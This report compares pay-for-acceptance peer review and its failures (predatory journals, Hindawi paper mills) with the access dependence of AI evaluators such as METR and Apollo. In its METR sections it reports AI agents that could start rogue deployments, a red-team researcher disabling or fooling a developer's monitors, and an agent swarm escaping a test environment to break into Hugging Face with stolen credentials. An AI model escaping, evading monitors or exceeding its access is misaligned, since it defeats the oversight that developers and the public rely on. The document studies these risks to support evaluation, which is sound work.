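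In the 2010 version by Bolton and colleagues, issuers can also buy only the most favourable ratings. This can bias the published verdicts even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an AI model has a dangerous ability, and three evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of overlooking it. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the best report has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean result. The inequality does not include this bias, which comes from the developer's ability to choose which reports to publish.

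### How AI evaluation changes the terms

Journals deal with millions of authors, so losing one hardly matters. An AI evaluator has only a handful of potential clients, so *V* is large for each. The same few evaluators work with several developers, so one damning report could worry all of an evaluator's clients at once. The effect on *r* is less certain. A developer can't easily dismiss an evaluator if only two or three organisations have the skills. It may also want a strict evaluator, because customers and governments won't trust a lenient one.

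New laws could give developers more choice of verifier. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, several recent American proposals would have private verifiers compete to certify developers, and the developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. This competition raises *r* if developers can switch to an easier verifier, and lowers it only if they compete for the strictest certificate, as authors with strong papers do in McCabe and Snyder's 2007 model.

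Confidentiality mainly lowers *q*. Any specialist can read a bad paper once a journal publishes it, and object, but an evaluator's evidence often stays with the developer. The essay *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes a process in which an auditor examines private information and gives outsiders only the conclusion. Its author calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism. The process can be the only way to use evidence that a developer won't publish, but outsiders can't check whether the conclusion follows from that evidence.

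Better access doesn't solve this, because the deeper an auditor looks, the more its verdict is likely to rest on material that nobody else can see. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important, partly because developers may use some dangerous systems only internally. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the public also can't know whether different companies evaluate risks consistently. Still, *q* is not zero, because employees can speak out, a second evaluator may disagree, and outsiders can test a model once it is on sale.

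Graded reports lower *q* too, because an evaluator can replace "serious" with "moderate" and defend the choice as a matter of judgement. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) models a similar situation in company auditing. The auditor has a preferred figure for the accounts but tolerates some deviation from it, because rejecting the manager's figure brings a loss. In one example, the auditor loses the square of the distance between the two figures by accepting and 1 by rejecting, and so accepts any figure within 1 of the preferred one. If rejecting brought a loss of 4, the auditor would accept any figure within 2.

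An evaluator tolerates a larger gap between the report and its own opinion when the client is valuable, just as it does when the cost of rejection is higher. Matsuno also shows that a manager who learns the auditor's exact preferred figure will propose the highest one the auditor will accept. A developer that sees a draft report could similarly press for the mildest wording.

A long run of favourable reports doesn't prove that payment has biased the evaluator. More than 99% of American public companies receive a clean audit opinion, and Matsuno's model suggests that this may be partly because auditors guide managers towards acceptable figures beforehand. AI evaluators might similarly persuade a developer to fix a problem before they write their report.

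Graded reports may reduce the pressure on evaluators in another way. An author needs a journal's acceptance to publish in it, but a developer can usually release a model without an evaluator's approval because, as the Frontier Model Forum describes the process, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A critical report therefore harms the developer less, which gives it less reason to punish the evaluator. If the law makes a certificate necessary or valuable, *r* is likely to rise.

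The harm from a lenient verdict may also appear late or never. The same is true of false papers, but other researchers can at least try to repeat an experiment. An evaluator that understates a 1% risk of disaster will probably never see the disaster, and if it happens, the evaluator can say that unlikely events sometimes happen. Even if the evaluator is eventually exposed, delay reduces the expected loss. In the invented example, if the $10 million loss came ten years later and the evaluator discounted future money at 10% a year, *qL* would fall from $500,000 to about $193,000. The expected gain from leniency would then rise from $100,000 to about $407,000.

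The size of the possible harm does little to correct this, because *L* is the evaluator's own loss, not the public's. An evaluator worth $10 million can lose no more than that, even if a model it passed causes $10 billion of damage.

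## What paying per accepted paper did to peer review

If charging a fee for each accepted paper makes journals lenient, many author-pays journals should accept a paper that no competent reviewer would approve. John Bohannon, a biologist turned journalist, tested this prediction for *Science* in 2013, during a boom in journals that charged fees and reviewed little. In 2023, Hindawi, an established author-pays publisher, retracted more than 8,000 papers. The fee contributed to all of this, but its role was smaller and more specific than its critics often claim.

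### A fake cancer drug

In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), Bohannon describes sending journals a fake paper about a chemical from a lichen that supposedly slows the growth of cancer cells. He made the faults easy to see. According to the text, higher doses had a stronger effect, but the graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. A second experiment was presented as evidence that the chemical made cells more sensitive to radiation, but the comparison cells received no radiation. He used a computer program to vary the chemical, the lichen and the type of cancer cell, so each journal got a different version from invented authors at invented African institutions.

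Bohannon explained how he chose the journals in an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, *Post Open Access Sting* (2013). He listed every publisher with at least one fee-charging open access journal, removed those that did not publish in English or had no biological, medical or chemical titles, and picked the best-matching journal from each remaining publisher. This left 304 journals, 167 from publishers listed only in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), 121 from publishers only on Beall's list of suspected predatory publishers, and 16 from publishers on both.

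By the time he wrote, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to have been abandoned. The rates below leave out the 49 journals that reached no decision.

| Group | Share that accepted |
|---|---|
| All journals that decided | 62% |
| Publishers on Beall's list | 82% |
| Publishers in the DOAJ | 45% |
| Journals that showed signs of review | 70% |
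| Journals that showed no sign of review | about 56% |

The last figure is calculated from the others. Surprisingly, journals that reviewed the paper accepted it more often than journals that apparently did not, probably because a sensible editor could reject such a paper at a glance, without sending it out for review. Only 106 journals showed any sign of review, and most of their comments concerned layout, formatting and language.

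Reviewers criticized the science in only 36 of the 304 submissions, and editors overruled them to accept 16 of those. McCabe and Snyder's model predicts this for a journal that earns more from accepting a paper than the acceptance costs it. The other acceptances are more ambiguous, because a journal may have skipped review to get the fee or its reviewers may have been incompetent.

Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals. Brembs, a neurobiologist, pointed out the missing control group on his blog the next day. The gap is serious because reviewers at subscription journals also miss planted errors, so without a comparison nobody can say how much of the 62% is due to the fee. Harnad, in his comment *The Science Peer Review Sting*, wanted subscription journals matched for field, age and impact factor, though he guessed the fee-charging ones would still have accepted more often. His guess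 seems reasonable, but the sting can't confirm it.

The sample also included only one journal per publisher, so somebody running a single website counted as much as a company with hundreds of titles. The acceptance rate therefore describes publishers, not the share of author-pays papers accepted without proper review, which could be much lower if most authors used the better publishers. Critics also objected that the high acceptance rate was unsurprising because nearly half the publishers were on Beall's list. The DOAJ result mostly answers that objection, because the directory was supposed to list legitimate journals and almost half of its publishers that reached a decision accepted the paper.

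### The market for unreviewed papers

Shen and Björk (2015), in *‘Predatory’ open access*, measured how much these journals published. Using the September 2014 version of Beall's list, they found 11,873 journals on the publishers' websites. About a third had no articles. They sampled 613 journals and counted the articles in each by hand. They grouped the sample by publisher size because journals from small publishers tend to carry more articles.

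Researchers estimated that predatory journals published 53,000 articles in 2010 and 420,000 in 2014, while the number of active journals rose from about 1,800 to 8,000. The 2014 total has a margin of error of about 91,000. It also shares the faults of Beall's list, which the researchers used to identify predatory journals and which they call highly controversial. The sample included *Remote Sensing*, for example, a journal with a genuine impact factor of 2.6, so some of the articles probably received real review.

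Authors paid predatory journals an average of $178 per article. The average across journals was higher, at $304, because the cheaper journals attracted more papers. Publishers with at least 100 titles charged nearly $800 an article and led the market until 2012, when they were overtaken by publishers with 10 to 99 titles, which charged an average of $104. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* found a similar price of about $100. Among reputable open access journals that charged fees, the average was $900 to $1,000. Shen and Björk estimated the whole predatory market at $74 million in 2014, compared with roughly $10.5 billion for journal subscriptions.

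They expected the growth to stop soon. Newer figures don't show whether it did. Cabells, an American company that sells a list of predatory journals, listed 10,000 titles in 2019, 15,000 in 2021 and 20,274 on January 30, 2026, according to Research Information's *Cabells’ Predatory Reports database passes 20,000-journal milestone* (2026). But a list can grow because its compilers work through a backlog, and Cabells credits a technology upgrade for many recent additions. ECOOM, a Belgian research-monitoring centre, found duplicates in the list and many journals without the standard serial number.

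A count of journals also doesn't measure how many papers they publish. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* counted articles in 25 medical journals from one predatory publisher. Output rose from 127 in 2012 to 544 in 2016, then fell to 298 in 2022. One publisher can't represent the whole market, but the example shows that a journal can stay on a list long after most of its authors have left.

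### Hindawi

Hindawi had real editors and reviewers, and its journals were in the main indexes, so it was not a predatory publisher in the ordinary sense. The American publisher Wiley bought it for $298 million in January 2021.

The trouble came through special issues, themed collections of papers for which a journal hands editorial control to a guest editor. Publishing analyst Christos Petrou reports in *Of Special Issues and Journal Purges* (2023) that Hindawi adopted special issues wholesale at about the time the Chinese Academy of Sciences put four of Hindawi's largest journals on a warning list. Other publishers' journals lost papers after such a warning, but Hindawi's output held up in 2021, probably because guest editors were bringing in so many manuscripts.

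Some of those manuscripts came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on an author list. Wiley staff later explained the method in *Tackling publication manipulation at scale*, a white paper published by Hindawi (2023). A mill would invent or steal a researcher's identity, or pay a real researcher, and propose a special issue on a broad theme. Once the journal agreed, the mill submitted its own papers, supplied the reviewers and had its guest editor accept the papers.

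Hindawi checked its guest editors, partly with outside databases of reviewers. People from the paper mills had already got into those databases, some of which ranked reviewers by how many reviews they had completed. BishopBlog (2023) describes one guest editor who apparently approved many nonsense manuscripts at two journals. The editor's name belonged to a doctoral student in Hong Kong, whose university concluded that somebody else had used his identity.

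Hindawi's integrity staff noticed suspicious patterns in 2022, as did independent researchers who look for fraud in their spare time. In September, Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) broke the news of the first mass retraction. Hindawi paused publication of all special issues from October 14 until mid-January, which cost $9 million in revenue in one quarter, as Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023) reported.

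Petrou took a random sample of 20 retracted articles and found that half had been submitted in 2021. The sample is small, but it suggests that paper mills began submitting almost as soon as the special issues appeared.

In March 2023 the index Web of Science removed 19 Hindawi journals, which had published half of the company's papers in 2022. Few journals can survive commercially without such a listing, because authors want the impact factor it brings. After the journal *Oncotarget* lost its listing, its output fell from about 9,000 papers a year to under 1,000. Petrou expected Hindawi to publish no more than 20,000 papers in 2023, a drop of about 60%.

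Removal from the index was only loosely related to retractions. Five of the 19 removed journals had reported no retractions since the start of 2022, while several journals that stayed in the index had reported some. Readers commenting on Petrou's article worried that the index had punished Wiley for being open, and that the next publisher to find a paper mill would deal with it quietly.

Meanwhile, Hindawi was re-examining thousands of papers it had published. At least two people assessed each one for signs such as irrelevant citations, meaningless text or copied reviews, and the company retracted any paper whose score passed a threshold. It also barred several hundred guest editors. By December, it had retracted over 8,000 papers in 2023, more than all publishers combined in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill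 articles* (2023). In *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, the metascientist James Heathers, writing as jamesclaims, put the eventual total at about 11,300.

Wiley estimated the lost revenue for that fiscal year at $35 million to $40 million, about an eighth of what it had paid for Hindawi. Wiley's share price had already fallen 17% after it announced the pause, cutting its market value by $420 million, though other parts of the company were also doing badly. *Wiley Reports Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2024 Results* shows research revenue down 3% for the year, and flat without Hindawi. Wiley then dropped the Hindawi name and moved the 200 or so surviving journals into its own portfolio.

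The white paper presents all this as an attack by outsiders on a system that relied on trust. Heathers disputes this, writing that special-issue scams were well known before August 2022 and that others had publicly reported signs of paper mills in Hindawi's journals before either company noticed. Both accounts could be true without anyone at Hindawi having knowingly sold acceptances. But each special issue brought in fees, and closer checks would have cost money and reduced the number of papers. According to a reader's comment at Retraction Watch, Hindawi's terms also ruled out refunds, so the company could keep the fee for a paper it later withdrew.

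In terms of the earlier inequality, the publisher gained from leniency with each paper it accepted but didn't incur the loss *L* until two years later. That loss was large enough to end the brand. This should make other publishers more careful, but it didn't protect readers during those two years.

### Growth at the large publishers

Hindawi had copied a commercially successful method from other publishers. MDPI, a Swiss author-pays publisher, published 110,000 papers in 2019 and 303,000 in 2022. Petrou found that at least 60% of its papers in recent years came through guest editors. At Frontiers, another Swiss publisher, the guest-edited share rose from 49% in 2016 to 70%. A reader of Petrou's article noted that some MDPI journals had scheduled more than ten special issues a day for 2023, which is more than any editor-in-chief can meaningfully oversee.

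Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024) studied the whole industry in *The strain on scientific publishing*, using data from publishers and their websites. They found that the main indexes held about 47% more articles from 2022 than from 2016, with no comparable rise in the number of working scientists. A few publishers accounted for a disproportionate share of the growth, some of them through special issues with short turnaround times. At MDPI, the average time from submission to acceptance had fallen to about 37 days.

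Speed doesn't prove that review was poor. A publisher can save weeks by chasing reviewers and employing more staff, and a paper can sit unread with a reviewer for months. The predatory journals that Shen and Björk sampled took a median of 2.7 months to publish an article, so speed would hardly distinguish them from MDPI. Hanson and colleagues were more suspicious of how little turnaround time varied among MDPI's journals. Thorough review ought to take longer for some papers and fields than for others.

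Editors see more of the review process than outsiders do, and some have resigned in protest. In August 2018 all ten senior editors of the MDPI journal *Nutrients* stepped down, alleging that the company had pressed them to accept papers of mediocre quality and importance. MDPI rejected the accusation. In late 2023 Wiley dismissed Robert Goodin, the founding editor of the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, and much of the editorial board left in protest. Anna Stilz, a philosopher on that board, blamed Wiley's new open access agreements. She wrote that more of the company's income now came from per-article fees, so it pushed its journals to publish as many articles as possible.

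Stilz was inferring the company's motive from outside, and she was not a neutral witness, having lost a dispute with it. Publishing more articles need not mean publishing bad ones either, since a philosophy journal that rejects nineteen papers in twenty could probably find a second one worth publishing. Still, her account is useful because it concerns a respected journal that had long been funded by subscriptions. If she was right, the pressure appeared when the method of payment changed, while the field, the editor and the authors stayed much the same.

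### Fraud as an organised trade

Paper mills operate across publishers. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues examined the networks behind them and estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole took about 15 years to double. Retractions were also increasing, but more slowly than the suspected fraud.

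In part of the study, Richardson and colleagues examined *PLOS ONE*, a large author-pays journal that names the editor responsible for each paper. They identified 45 editors who had accepted far more later-retracted papers than chance would explain. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of its retracted ones.

Every editor at *PLOS ONE* works under the same payment model, so the fee can't explain why a few accepted so many bad papers while thousands of others did not. Friendship, bribery or carelessness among those few explains it better. Some of the concentration may also come from how the journal investigates, since a retraction leads it to check the same editor's other papers. The fee could still matter if it made the publisher slower to audit its editors.

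*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in January 2026, suggests that a journal's prestige offers limited protection against paper mills. The researchers trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles, then used it to search the cancer literature for similar ones. In the top 10% of journals by impact factor, the model flagged nearly 12% of papers from 2022 (3,383 of 28,991). A flag shows only that a paper resembles paper-mill articles, and honest scientists also write formulaic abstracts. But the flagged share was low in the early 2000s, and many high-impact cancer journals get most of their income from subscriptions.

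### Why authors pay for weak review

A journal can sell acceptance of papers it hasn't read only if somebody wants it. Shen and Björk believe that most authors in predatory journals know what they are doing and gamble that nobody evaluating their CV will check the journal titles. But Yeo-Teh and Tang cite a study of 300 papers in journals deemed predatory, which found that 70% of the corresponding authors were unaware of the journals' nature.

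Neither is conclusive, because Shen and Björk didn't survey any authors, and authors caught publishing in a predatory journal have an obvious reason to plead ignorance. Deception certainly happens. A US court ordered OMICS Group, one of the biggest predatory publishers, to pay more than $50.1 million for deceptive practices. But in a survey that Aczel and colleagues describe, although lack of awareness was a major factor, some scholars said they would keep using such journals if their institutions recognised the papers.

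Demand for predatory journals is strong where employers count papers without reading them. Researchers who interviewed 30 academics at two Nigerian universities found that the universities required "international" publication and that Western journals were hard to get into. Predatory journals, with their American or European postal addresses, let academics meet the requirement. Shen and Björk found that American authors published 6 articles in predatory journals for every 100 in Web of Science journals, while Indian authors published 277 and Nigerian authors 1,580.

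Publishers charged American and Nigerian authors under the same model, so the difference must come largely from other factors, such as hiring rules, money and access to better journals. The problem also occurs in richer countries. About 5% of 46,000 researchers seeking promotion in Italy had published in a journal on Beall's list, according to an analysis that Yeo-Teh and Tang cite.

Low prices are consistent with this account. An earlier survey of reputable open access journals found that authors in poorer countries paid 39% of fees from their own pockets, compared with 10% in richer countries. Authors who use their own money to add a publication to their CV will look for a cheap journal.

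### How much of this the fee explains

People in the industry disagree about the cause roughly as their positions would suggest. STM (2026), the trade association of scientific publishers, blames organised fraudsters who exploit the pressure to publish, and says little against the fees on which many of its members depend. *Journals Operating Predatory Practices Are Systematically Eroding the Science Ethos* (Timmis, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an editorial by a group of microbiologists, blames both the publishers' pursuit of fees and the "publish or perish" culture that sends authors to them, but offers no way to divide the blame between the two.

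The case against author fees is strongest for predatory journals. A journal that nobody wants to read can't sell subscriptions, so most of the 8,000 predatory journals active in 2014 would have had no income without money from authors. *Experimental & Clinical Cardiology* relied on subscriptions for 17 years under a respectable Canadian publisher. Investors of obscure background then bought it and introduced a fee of $1,200 per article. Output rose from 63 articles in 2013 to more than 1,000 in 2014, which amounts to over $1.2 million in fees at the list price. But the owners changed along with the payment model, and honest owners would presumably have used the same fee differently.

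Open-access journals that charge more tend to be cited more. Björk and Solomon (2015), in *Article processing charges in OA journals*, found a correlation of 0.40 between price and citation impact across journals, or 0.67 when journals were weighted by number of articles. *PLOS Biology*, with its high fee and high impact factor, was therefore not an isolated case. If the fee alone corrupted review, the most expensive journals should be the worst, since they gain most from each acceptance. The correlation doesn't show that fees are harmless, though, because selective journals review many papers that they never publish and so must charge more for those they accept.

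Subscription publishers have their own scandals. In 2014 Springer and IEEE, an engineering society, withdrew more than 120 computer-generated gibberish papers from conference proceedings sold to subscribers. In 2017 Springer retracted 107 papers from *Tumor Biology* for faked peer review, all published while the journal was subscription-based. The main difference is scale. No subscription publisher has retracted 8,000 papers in a year, as Hindawi did, although sleuths looked especially hard at Hindawi, and a publisher that investigates less will retract fewer papers.

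Hindawi's earlier years provide a partial comparison. It had charged authors for years before 2020, with smaller scandals. It collapsed after it let thousands of barely known guest editors decide what to accept, so the fee alone was not enough to cause the collapse. The fee probably explains why the company wanted so many special issues, because each accepted paper brought in more money. A subscription publisher gains much less, at least in the short run, from publishing a few thousand extra articles.

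On this evidence, the fee did most harm by rewarding volume. It made predatory journals possible and gave legitimate publishers a reason to expand faster than they could supervise. There is much less evidence that it also led editors at ordinary journals to accept papers they knew were bad. That evidence is mainly Bohannon's 16 overruled reviews and the complaints of editors who resigned. Nobody has tried sending the same flawed papers to matched journals with and without fees, which would settle the question.

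If Hindawi had charged for submissions instead of acceptances, it would still have profited from attracting as many manuscripts as possible, and a guest editor working for a paper mill would still have accepted the mill's papers.

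## Dependence on developers for access rather than money

An evaluator that takes no fee has no reason to maximize volume as Hindawi did, but it can still lose a great deal if it writes a damaging report. METR refuses developers' money, yet it can't study an unreleased model or learn how a company monitors its AI agents unless the company cooperates. In the earlier inequality, *V* could just as well stand for that cooperation as for a renewed contract.

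### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

Free tokens are a smaller part of the problem than access that only developers can grant. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that several developers gave METR continuing free access for research, even when no evaluation was under way. A developer annoyed by one report could therefore set back unrelated research by ending that access. METR promises to disclose, in each assessment of a company, any conflict of interest that it could not remove. If METR lost the free tokens, donors could in principle pay for the same use of public models, but they could not buy access to a company's unreleased models or monitoring records.

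Some groups need less from developers. Redwood Research, which reviews developers' safety arguments, would regret losing its official relationships with them but would survive, according to a reply under the essay on third-party risk assessment by Buck. A group that works mostly from published evidence can risk offending a company, but it can't answer questions for which only the company holds the evidence. These include most questions about how developers use AI internally.

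Medical journals have a similar interest that doesn't depend on author fees. A drug company may advertise in a journal, and when the journal publishes a favourable trial of its drug, the company may order reprints in bulk to give to doctors. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten such trials leads to a $500,000 order. Accepting a trial is then worth $50,000 to the journal on average, far more than most APCs, although the author pays nothing. Access differs from reprint income because an evaluator needs it to do the work, whereas a journal that loses a reprint order can still judge papers just as well.

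### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The best evidence on access dependence comes from METR. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it published the results in May as its *Frontier Risk Report*. The assessment examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

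Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

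METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one able to withstand a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of its access let METR state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

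Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider with only API access could not have run this test. METR notes that an Anthropic employee initiated the test, separately from the pilot.

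None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval, so this made METR more independent. METR nevertheless says that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

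Any company could leave METR's assessment silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for publication. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could read METR's findings and then withdraw. Readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that started. If six had taken part and the two with the worst monitoring had left, METR could have described the remaining four accurately and still given too favourable a picture of the industry. The same bias arises when a developer hires several evaluators and publishes only the best result.

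Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a cut only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark these cuts in the text.

METR then describes how its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. METR says it still stands by its claims and conclusions, and it wants clearer standards for what future assessors should see and publish.

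That reply is fairly convincing about the main conclusion. METR told four companies whose cooperation it needs that their agents could plausibly have gone rogue, which an evaluator eager to please wouldn't write. Any careful evaluator would also drop some weak claims. The omissions are a problem only if METR applied a stricter test to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

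The missing comparisons between companies matter more. Bad news about the whole industry does little harm to each company, because its rivals share the embarrassment. If METR had reported that one company's monitoring was far worse than the others', that company would have had a reason to leave the pilot or refuse the next one. So METR's dependence on access probably did less damage to its verdict on the industry than to what readers could learn about any one developer.

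According to Buck, comparisons put pressure on companies to behave better, but they also give a company more to lose by sharing private information. If METR's aim was to describe the overall level of risk, it made sense to avoid comparisons in order to get better evidence. But that choice poorly served any regulator or customer who has to decide whether to trust a particular company.

### Who decides what gets published

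METR had much less freedom in its early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that nobody should describe METR as having audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. METR conducted those pilots under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The terms have since improved, but companies still control much of the evidence.

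| Work | What the evaluator could publish |
|---|---|
| METR's early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | No right to disclose findings outside the companies |
| Some later METR evaluations | Reports that the company had reviewed and approved |
| METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report | A public review, with comments on Anthropic's redactions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | METR's own text, using only the non-public facts each company had approved |
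| Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request and Apollo's account of their effect |

The review of Anthropic's risk report shows one way to limit the harm from redaction. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts, and METR commented publicly on what the company had cut. Readers don't see the redacted material, but they learn whether an outside reviewer thinks it matters. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to stay on good terms with Anthropic to keep its access.

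Confidentiality also limits what an evaluator's staff can say between reports. METR assigns information to six levels of secrecy and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model are allowed to know which company made it. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a developer. For example, they may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that no company has a model capable of a given task.

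These rules are reasonable, because a company won't share secrets with people who repeat them, and a leak about an unreleased model could help competitors or an attacker. But they also mean that the people who know most about a developer are often the least free to discuss it. Because METR keeps each evaluation separate even internally, fewer colleagues can notice a mistake.

Some secrecy comes from evaluators themselves. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of privacy and requires a reason to lower it, because some of its research could be dangerous if misused. A reader who finds a gap in an evaluator's report may not know whether the omission protects the public, the developer's trade secrets or the developer's reputation.

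### People who move between evaluators and developers

Evaluating a frontier model takes nearly the same skills as building one. Kahn reported that developers often hire evaluators' staff. People also move from developers to evaluators. AVERI's Brundage and Apollo's board member Kokotajlo both came from OpenAI.

Former insiders know where to look and which explanations to distrust. Both of these men have also pressed for more outside scrutiny of developers, so having worked for a developer hardly proves loyalty to it. Shareholdings are a simpler problem, because other evaluators could copy Apollo's recusal rule.

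A future job is harder to deal with, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now but no current interest to declare. An evaluator could ask staff to report job talks and could then take them off the relevant project. A ban on joining a developer for a year or two afterwards would be stronger, but would make recruiting even harder for organisations that already can't match developers' pay. There is little systematic evidence on how often staff move or whether these moves affect their reports.

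A developer might also try to buy an evaluator outright, and the prospect of a sale gives the evaluator's owners far more at stake than their next contract. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. It later became one of four outside assessors working inside OpenAI.

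### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can make an evaluator's work harder without changing the contract, because evaluators also rely on the developer's employees to explain what they are seeing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

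About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. On October 8 the three published a letter in which they denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

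According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

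The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

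The two accounts of Korbak's case may conflict less than they seem to, because an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share. But a company can also use such a rule as a pretext, and an outsider can't tell which happened without knowing what Korbak sent to METR and what OpenAI's policy allowed. The stated reason for Wang's dismissal had nothing to do with METR, so contact with the evaluator can't easily explain all three dismissals.

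The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. An OpenAI employee who has to answer an evaluator's question now knows that METR's main contact lost his job and that he attributes this to how he dealt with METR, so the cautious response is to say less. The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it announced further assessments by METR, though critics consider the access too restricted.

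### Embedding evaluators in the company

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them by citing the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders usually test the final version of a model, but the incident arose long before that stage, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and an evaluator can't learn about these by questioning the model.

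The promise left the terms open. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories, set out what evaluators should insist on:

- full editorial control, with no payment that depends on the findings and no other significant business with the developer;
- several evaluators in each company, who may say publicly where they disagree;
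- publication of findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report;
- access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

The letter's signatories include people who run or work for evaluators, so it partly reflects their own interests, though independent academics signed it too. It addresses several of the weaknesses METR found in its pilot. Time-limited redactions would eventually let readers see what a company had removed, and evaluators who can publish their disagreements would be harder for a company to play off against one another. The letter mentions retaliation through lawsuits and lost funding, but has no specific answer to the easiest form,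 which is not inviting the evaluator back.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed on September 30. Apollo wants embedded evaluators to test specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on whether they hold up. It borrows from auditing practice in other high-stakes industries and calls its principles a minimal starting point. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build. Testing stated claims helps an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill, because people will notice if it drops a question the developer has publicly claimed to answer, such as whether its monitors would detect a scheming model.

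Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. They would begin with how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intended.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude.

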